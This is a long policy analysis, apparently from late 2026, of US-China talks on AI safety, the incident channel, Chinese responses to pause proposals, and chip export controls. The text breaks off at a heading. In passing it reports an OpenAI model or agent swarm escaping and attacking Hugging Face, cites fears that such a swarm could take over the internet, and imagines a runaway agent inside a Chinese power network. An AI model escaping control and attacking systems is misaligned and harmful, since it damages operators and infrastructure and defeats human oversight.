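Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence. According to the English version of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese word for "safety", 安全, also means "security", so the risks could include a cyberattack as well as a model behaving in unintended ways.

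The sentence goes a little further than Xi's public line in July, when he asked all countries to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen he asked this of the United States specifically and tied it to bilateral coordination. Because the statement comes from Xi and appears in an official text, it is authoritative evidence that Beijing wants the subject on the agenda with Washington. But it only describes what Xi thinks the two countries *should* do. The only agreement Xinhua reports from the meeting is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

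American officials described a more productive conversation. The next day, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), on the whole Asia trip, but the two claims about AI that attracted attention came from television interviews.

#### "Minimum guardrails"

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence and agreed that both had a strong interest in it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but acknowledged that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so its quotations are second-hand and the exact wording is uncertain.

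Even so, the quotation is much weaker than the headline above it. Trump said the leaders agreed that they were interested and that both thought guardrails would be good to have, but he could not say what the guardrails were. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the meeting contains the phrase "minimum guardrails" or anything like it, so the phrase is Trump's, and Xi has not publicly adopted it.

#### Humans in military decisions

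The second claim is more specific. Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, and called this one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the commitment:

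- that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These promises are different. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle by itself would break the first, but it might be acceptable under the second and third, since attacking one vehicle is hardly a major operation. The word "involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement. For example, an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

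China's text does not contain any of the three, and it does not mention the armed forces or weapons in connection with AI. Xi's general sentence about human control could cover military systems too, and if the Americans understood it that way, Bessent may have been reporting in good faith. Leaders also say things in private that they prefer not to publish, and Xinhua says the two men discussed other international issues but does not list them. So the Chinese account does not show that Bessent was wrong.

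The understanding that Bessent described is weaker than the nuclear commitment made in Lima because China has not publicly acknowledged it. Both governments published the Lima commitment, so Xi would suffer some embarrassment if he abandoned it. If he ignored the understanding, he would break no promise that his government has acknowledged, and Chinese commanders have received no public instruction to follow. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. If China officially confirmed any one of Bessent's three versions, the understanding would become a real but modest addition to the Lima statement.

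### Did the November round take place?

Both September texts included a promise to meet again by the end of November. Xinhua's two accounts of Shenzhen and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mention no such meeting other than the leaders' own conversation, so it is unclear whether officials met separately.

Washington may have intended nothing more than the leaders' meeting. Yonhap took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the presidents' expected meeting at APEC, and Trump could fairly claim to have exchanged views on SI there. This reading fits the Chinese text less well. The Chinese text is a promise of the next session of a dialogue, and Beijing counts the officials' exchange at the trade talks as the first session. One sentence from Xi in an hour-long summit would hardly count as the next.

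Like the AI dialogue, the Board of Trade came out of the May summit. Ng reported that it first met by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the day of the Shenzhen summit and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The two governments evidently publicise such meetings when they have progress to report. Their silence about an AI round makes it somewhat more likely that none took place, though officials could also have met quietly because the subject was sensitive or because they made no progress.

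If the round did not happen, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI. That would be discouraging, because an agreement to meet is the easiest kind to carry out.

### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is the most practical item in the September texts, but it is also the least finished. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue but had only "agreed to establish" the channel. Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen, eight weeks later, do not mention the channel.

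Berkowitz reported that some people had compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison overstates the AI channel, which the White House and Chinese texts each cover in about one sentence. When Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, they signed a memorandum that specified the circuits and equipment, and each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

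The first gap in the September texts is that they set no threshold for which incidents warrant a call. Washington's proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats, but the texts refer only to "incidents". In July, an OpenAI model escaped and attacked the website Hugging Face. Had it attacked a Chinese website instead, Beijing would presumably have wanted a call. Under the American proposal, Washington might not have had to make one, since a break-in at one company is not obviously a threat to national security. If the threshold is too low, the line will fill with ordinary hacking complaints, of which each country has plenty against the other, but if it is too high, the first warning may come after the damage.

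The texts do not name an office to staff the line either. Bessent and He negotiated it, but finance and trade officials do not normally monitor networks around the clock. In the United States, the work might go to the agencies that defend civilian networks or to the White House itself. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of State Security and the foreign ministry could each claim the role. A warning that has to pass through three bureaucracies could easily arrive after the attack.

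The AI line could also overlap with a military one. In September the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. That agreement appears in a separate paragraph below China's eight points. If an AI system interfered with a naval radar, the incident would seem to belong on both lines, and officers on one might not know what civilians had said on the other.

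The hardest gap concerns what happens after an alert. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American company has lost control of an AI agent, which is now inside a Chinese power company's network. Beijing would want to know how the agent works, how to remove it and whether copies exist elsewhere. The company may consider the answers trade secrets, and the US government may worry that they would show how to attack American systems. The September texts don't require Washington to answer, or Beijing to refrain from retaliating while it waits.

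Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say "It was our AI, and we did not order it." An honest warning would need supporting evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what evidence they would accept. Regular exercises with fictional incidents could help officials learn whom to call and what to ask. CBS News reported that analysts valued the September steps mainly for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The AI channel can provide that benefit only if its group meets.

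Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that they would probably decide there on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The leaders will therefore have urgent trade business, and the officials responsible for it, He and Bessent, would also have to finish the AI channel. The action plan the two sides promised in Shenzhen could give the channel an institutional base if its drafters name an office in each capital and set a date for a first test call.

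## Would China accept limits on AI development?

No Chinese official has publicly offered to limit how capable AI may become, and in September 2026 China's foreign ministry condemned the best-known American proposal for a slowdown. Chinese foreign-policy experts want talks with Washington, but mostly about warnings, testing and military uses. Much of their criticism of a pause concerns who would write the rules and who would gain from them, so China might accept a limit on better terms. The terms it would require depend on what Beijing believes about superintelligence.

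### What each belief would mean for a negotiation

If the Chinese leadership wants to build superintelligence first, it would resist a limit that prevented this, unless it expected to lose the race. A government that expects to lose has good reason to want a limit, but its rival then has little reason to agree.

If China's leaders fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, they have much less to gain from building it first. They would also have a reason to negotiate with the United States, because restraining Chinese labs would not remove the danger if American labs carried on.

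If China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they are not racing to build it, but they also have little reason to make sacrifices for a ban. They could easily promise not to build it, but a ban would probably have to restrict computing power or the training of large models, and China wants both for its factories and hospitals. Sceptical leaders would also wonder why Washington was so keen on a ban, and might well suspect a trap.

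China's plans set targets for using AI but none for superintelligence, which is most consistent with disbelief in superintelligence, though Xi's warnings about loss of control suggest some fear. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), contributor Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes a Chinese approach that treats AGI as a capability to build into the whole economy, with no single endpoint. People who think of AGI this way may find it hard to see what a limit would stop other than economic growth.

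### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the belief matters. Each government either restrains its AI development or races, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented values for how much each outcome is worth to China.

| Outcome | China wants to be first | China has some fear of losing control | China has a strong fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
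| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| China restrains, the US races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| China races alone | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Restraint pays if the chance of US restraint is above | never | 2/3 | 1/4 |

If China wants to be first, it does better by racing whatever the United States does. China gets 5 instead of 4 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the United States races. But China gets more if both countries hold back (4) than if both race (2), so even an ambitious government could gain from a limit that neither side could break. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

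Whether China would accept a limit also depends on how likely it thinks it is to win a race. If winning is worth 5 and losing 0, then valuing a mutual race at 2 means that China gives itself a 40 per cent chance of winning. If it thought its chance was above 80 per cent, the race would be worth more than the 4 it assigns to a mutual limit, and it would refuse even a limit that neither side could break.

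If China has some fear of losing control, the value of racing alone falls to 3. Let *p* be the chance that the United States restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to China on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 2/3. If the fear is strong, racing is worth 1 whatever the United States does, and restraint is better when *p* exceeds 1/4. Even a fearful China needs some trust that the United States will restrain itself, because in every column China does better to race if it is certain that the United States will race.

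The example treats each government as a single decision-maker that chooses only once, whereas real governments could hold back for six months, watch each other and decide again. It also leaves out companies, third countries and inspectors, and it does not let China trade restraint for something else, such as chips. It has no column for a government that does not believe in superintelligence, because such a government sees neither the prize nor the danger.

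The zeros in the table may also be wrong. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligent system, China might suffer just as much whether it had raced or not. A government that believed this would want to negotiate even with a rival it deeply distrusted. The value of 4 for mutual restraint is equally open to dispute, since many Chinese critics think a pause would mainly benefit the United States.

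### What Chinese experts propose

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants the US and China to start with small steps. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from the week of Trump's visit in May 2026, Xiao wrote that calls for sweeping frameworks "may be unrealistic" because the two governments trust each other so little. Xiao proposes exchanges on how to test AI, exercises with simulated accidents, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. Xiao hopes these contacts will gradually build enough trust to manage shared risks.

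By September, Xiao had more specific suggestions. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations that use AI, a list of protected infrastructure, and named emergency contacts in each government. Xiao also wants the two sides to compare what they expect of companies before a model's release. That could delay the release of a dangerous model, but a laboratory could still build it and use it internally.

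Xiao also criticised Beijing for not yet publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue and for leaving the United States to propose many of the topics. Foreign governments therefore do not know what China would ask for in return for accepting a limit, and Chinese officials may not have decided.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has given the clearest account of what China would refuse. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, an article in *China Daily*, set out three principles for cooperation:

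- *Reciprocity.* The two countries can exchange testing methods and report incidents to each other, but one side cannot write the standards while the other submits to inspection. Cai rules out using safety tests as a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering details.
- *Boundaries.* The talks can cover cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and red lines in nuclear command. Safety must not become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services in general.
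- *Openness.* Developing countries should help to make the rules, and a few technological powers should not form a closed club.

The second principle may be a greater obstacle to a development limit than the first. Engineers might find a way to check compliance without reading a company's training data. But the most advanced models are civilian products, so any limit on them would restrict civilian AI. Cai would presumably accept this only if the restriction were narrow and addressed a specific danger.

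Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes building on the 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and later applying it to other strategic weapons. Experts would also break nuclear decision-making into steps and identify those where using AI is too dangerous. Sun considers a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and advises both governments against rushing into detailed military talks. The proposal would limit military uses of AI but not its general capabilities.

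The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, is closer to power than these scholars, so its concern about loss of control over AI deserves more weight. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived, it published a paper on how the two countries could coexist. According to the aisafetychina newsletter, the paper warned that loss of control could set off crises, including nuclear, biological and financial ones, and argued that only China and the United States have the means to lead other countries towards an effective framework. Shi reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the paper proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the way forward, almost the same phrase that the two governments used for their relationship that week.

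*The Great Changes in the World* (CICIR, 2026) says that China's relations with the United States have entered a phase translated as "strategic stalemate". The term recalls Mao Zedong's theory of protracted war, in which stalemate is the middle phase, when the weaker side has stopped losing ground. If CICIR meant it in that sense, it does not think China needs to accept limits on AI out of weakness.

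Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has probably done the most to make the case abroad for cooperation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Fu urged China and the United States to work together against the risks of runaway AI but thought the prospects bleak (Zhao, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*). In an article that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), Fu complained that some countries were shutting down platforms where scientists cooperate. A year later, in Munich, Fu called for cooperation on catastrophic risks. But Fu has retired and can no longer make an offer on Beijing's behalf.

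### How China received the calls for a pause

In October 2025, more than 800 scientists and public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a halt to developing AI that surpasses people (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). The Chinese government does not appear to have responded officially.

The statement did prompt the *People's Daily* conversation in which the scientist Zeng Yi recommended slowing down a little. In the English version by Zeng and Peng, Zeng expects that rewarding answers people prefer, the usual way of teaching a model human values, will fail with superintelligence. Zeng also says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless AI development in the absence of rules. China is one of those countries, so the argument applies to Beijing as well as Washington.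 *China Daily* added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

A proposal from the American company Anthropic received a colder response. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, provided that leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), pointed out that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public three days before the statement and released two powerful new models five days after it. The paper also argued that laboratories can train models in secret, and that several generations of AI would come and go while diplomats negotiated.

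The Fudan researchers' most distinctively Chinese objection was that Anthropic's safety rules do not restrict most foreign military and intelligence work. The company refuses to let its AI conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The researchers also cited a report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether a company that helps US intelligence should decide when Chinese laboratories stop.

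The danger could be real even if these doubts about motive are justified. Much of the Fudan critique also comes from Americans, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The Fudan researchers concluded that company initiatives are unlikely to work without enforcement by states, which weakens the case for a pause among companies but supports an agreement between governments.

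On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and tighter controls on chips for China. He expected the controls to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the *Global Times*. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

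Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Stan thought the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The Associated Press instead linked the ministry's criticism that week to a separate dispute over American accusations that Chinese companies had copied the abilities of US models. Guo's statement is therefore more reliable evidence of the official reaction to Amodei.

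The *Global Times* was harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The *Global Times* also quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who said it was contradictory to ask China to cooperate on pacing while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian, who had spent the year arguing for cooperation on AI safety, told the paper that Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open-source models. The essay had therefore antagonised one of the Chinese experts most likely to help.

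Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before Guo spoke, so Beijing was not responding to an American government offer. Guo also condemned confrontation but did not say that slower development would be bad. On 28 September, after the two presidents had agreed to hold talks, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The events of September show that China will reject a slowdown that comes with measures to hold China back, but not how it would respond to one that applied equally to both countries.

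### Would a pause freeze the American lead?

The most serious Chinese objection is that a pause would keep the United States ahead. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times* that American companies want everyone else to slow down because staying ahead has become harder. Ma added that "no company will actually slow down".

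In the worked example, this objection lowers the value of mutual restraint. If a pause that locked China into second place were worth only 1.5 to it, an ambitious China would prefer a mutual race, worth 2, and would not sign however much it trusted the United States. A China that strongly feared losing control might still accept, because any race is worth only 1 to it, but it would have to put the chance of American restraint above 2/3 instead of 1/4.

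Whether a limit preserves the American lead depends on its design. If both countries stop training new models on the same day, the gap remains. If they instead agree on a capability ceiling somewhat above today's best American model, American laboratories will reach it first and have to stop, while Chinese laboratories can continue until they reach it too. The gap then closes, unless chip controls keep China from reaching the ceiling. A ceiling is therefore much better for Beijing than a pause, but harder for Washington to offer because the United States could lose its lead.

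The objection also assumes that China would otherwise catch up. Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford University report which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But that figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It is weak evidence of which country could automate AI research first, since the American advantage in computing power may matter more for that. If Chinese leaders came to expect the gap to widen, they would have a reason to accept a limit, because it would protect them from losing the race.

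### A right to develop, and a place to write the rules

China also treats development as a right. Xi's 2023 governance initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The *Global Times* used the same principle when it accused Amodei of portraying China's "legitimate development" as a threat. The argument appeals to poorer countries because they see rich countries proposing limits on a technology those countries already have.

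A limit on the most advanced models would not have to interfere much with the right to develop. China does not need stronger models to meet its targets for AI use, and a country that wants AI for its clinics and schools may not need them either. The right to develop is a strong objection to chip controls and broad limits on computing power, but a much weaker one to a rule that stops a few laboratories from building a system nobody knows how to control. A failure of such a system would also harm countries that had not chosen to take the risk.

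China's third objection is about where governments should make the rules. In the same 28 September remarks, Guo said China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Sun insists that US-China cooperation should not become a "G2", in which the two countries settle the world's affairs between them. American statements add to Chinese suspicion. According to the Fudan account of the May summit, Bessent wanted to put "U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

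The US and China could reach an agreement first and then take it to the UN, as Sun proposes for the nuclear statement. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly, when Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts that other governments then amended. But the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any, and many developing countries still resent this. If an AI agreement let only American and Chinese companies work at the frontier, it would create the closed club that Cai opposes. China would find it easier to defend a ceiling that applied to everyone.

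### The organisation that China built instead

China has put more visible effort into building its own international organisation than into reaching a deal with Washington. On 16 July 2026 foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai. The 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

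Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says WAICO's founding agreement promises "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. Xi presented the organization as a response to a call from the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO's members mostly need computing power, training and cheap models, so they have little reason to ask for limits. The United States is not a member, so a limit adopted there would bind China but not its main rival.

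WAICO also suggests that Beijing is flexible about the UN. According to China Economic Review, the organisation is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spared Beijing some embarrassment by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. China evidently accepts rule-making outside the UN when it has a leading role and developing countries take part. It may therefore object to a two-power agreement less because of the UN than because it would appear to be abandoning those countries.

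Founding and hosting an organisation takes more resources than giving a speech, so WAICO is fairly good evidence that China wants influence over AI's rules and a large market for Chinese technology. Beijing has also agreed to talks with Washington, so WAICO does not show that China has chosen it over those talks. But according to Xiao, some people in Washington see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica. PBS reported that Pax Silica is an American-led group for AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India.

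WAICO and Pax Silica could still be useful if Washington and Beijing ever agreed on a limit. Companies might try to escape it by training models in third countries, and Chinese companies already access advanced Nvidia chips through partners abroad. Countries that host large data centres would therefore have to apply the limit too. China could ask WAICO's members to apply it, and the United States could ask Pax Silica's members.

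## Is Washington willing to negotiate, and what do chip controls do to the talks?

The Trump administration is willing to talk to China about AI and exchange warnings of accidents, but it has not offered to limit what American companies may build. Its chip export controls have not kept Beijing away from the talks, but they make a shared limit on AI development harder to accept in China. Congress is also making the controls harder for any president to trade away.

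### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he also argued that winning would help with the dangers. The next day he wrote online that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

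Trump's tone had softened by November, just after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January. He told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). China does have some rules, including a requirement that companies test and register their public chatbots, but like the United States, it does not limit AI development.

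Reports differ on what Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) have "globalist regulation" instead. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) traces "robust" to the White House press pool, whose reporters type up remarks in a hurry for colleagues outside the room. "Globalist" is probably correct, because Trump often uses the word.

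The difference matters for China because a president who opposes "robust" regulation is against any strict rules, while one who opposes "globalist" regulation might still sign an American law or a bilateral deal with Beijing. However, both versions of the sentence also reject "anything to control and stifle SI", and a limit on development would surely do both.

The administration has been stricter in practice than Trump's language suggests. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted in September of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release of an advanced model would formalize what the administration already does. The White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has also told frontier developers to hire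 outside safety auditors by 31 December. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing safeguards in September while Trump rejected them in public. So the White House will hold back a particular model when it sees a danger, but it resists a general rule that would limit its own discretion.

### The American case for slowing down

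Much of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask governments to use those tools.

In his September essay, Amodei called for actually slowing AI development because AI was getting better at building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness, and said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". Elon Musk also supported the call.

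In November Amodei turned the appeal into a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Its most unusual part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

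Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Yet some members of Congress want similar things. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills, none of them law, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
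- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These domestic bills would not bind China, but they matter to a negotiation because Washington cannot reliably promise that its companies will stay under a limit without the legal power to enforce it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing that power, but it has only one Republican backer. Even with Democrats running both houses, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

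### How China figures in the case against

Opponents of limits mostly want to keep the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne. His worry is more specific than Trump's and does not depend on anyone building superintelligence.

They also doubt that Beijing would keep its word, and the trade truce gives them some evidence. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise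 all at once. Beijing holds back concessions in case Washington gets tougher, so slow delivery is a bargaining tactic and need not mean bad faith. But slow delivery on an AI limit would be much harder to detect than a shortfall in soybean purchases, which are easy to count.

A third complaint is that the big laboratories want rules that would keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trump had attacked the same people in September for the opposite reason, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two objections cannot both be right about the same rule. Sacks's objection is the more plausible one for licences and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is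 less plausible for the speed limit, which would apply only to companies whose models are strong enough to build their successors.

The case against slowing down AI development relies heavily on the claim that China is racing. Trump said in September that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. The argument is that China will not slow down if America does, so America will lose its lead and the world will still get dangerous AI, but under Chinese control. This holds only if Beijing wants to build the most powerful AI, its laboratories could overtake American ones during the delay, and that outcome would be worse than the danger of rushing.

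The first of these claims is weak, since China's plans set targets for using AI but none for superintelligence. The second depends on the size of the American lead and on whether China would keep its pace. If American laboratories were nine months ahead, to take a hypothetical figure, and the Chinese kept their pace, one 90-day wait would cut the lead by a third and three would eliminate it. But the Chinese might slow down too. If they progress partly by copying American models, as American officials allege, they would have less to copy when the Americans slowed.

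If China's leaders are not racing, a short American delay is less dangerous, because Beijing is unlikely to rush resources into exploiting it. But Chinese companies would still compete for customers and their models would keep getting better at hacking, so Bessent's worry would remain. The United States would also gain less from a treaty, since there would be no Chinese crash programme to stop. Doubts that China is racing therefore strengthen the case for American rules at home more than the case for a deal with Beijing.

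### What China may buy, and what it may rent

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip that Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and each sale needs a licence. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in doing so.

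Chinese companies had another way to get computing power, which was to rent it from data centres abroad. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this in mid-November with a rule that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out the main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
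- Buyers of such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned companies.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. By 2024 American companies were building clusters of about 100,000 chips, so a Chinese laboratory could still rent enough chips for modest experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting work among them.

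### Does Washington gain leverage?

One theory is that the controls give American negotiators something to trade. China wants computing power, so Washington could offer more of it in return for limits on dangerous AI. Such a trade might be easy to arrange because Bessent runs both the AI talks and the Treasury, which developed the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

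The theory works only if Beijing wants what Washington is withholding. The few orders for the H200 suggest that Beijing places little value on permission to buy more of them. It probably values access to rented chips more, since renting has let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. Renting may also help explain the weak demand for the H200, because a company that can rent a Blackwell has less need to buy an H200. If H200 orders rise after the grace period ends in February, that will suggest that the new rule hurts and that Beijing would value relief from it.

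Beijing must also believe that Washington would deliver the relief. Accepting a limit is worthwhile only if the value of the relief to China, multiplied by the probability Beijing assigns to getting it, exceeds what China would lose from the limit. If the relief is worth twice that loss, for example, Beijing must think the probability is above one half. Congress is lowering that probability. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If such bills became law, a president could not promise relief without Congress.

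Washington has not publicly said what it wants in return for lifting the chip controls either. In its announcement, the Commerce Department says the rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions, but it doesn't mention any step on AI safety that China could take to have them lifted. Without such a condition, the controls may slow China down but give it no reason to change its behaviour.

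There is also some evidence that China has leverage over the United States. Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed chip restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump was speculating about Lutnick's motives, but if he was right, fear of Beijing's reaction held back chip controls before they had won any concessions.

### Or does Beijing see containment?

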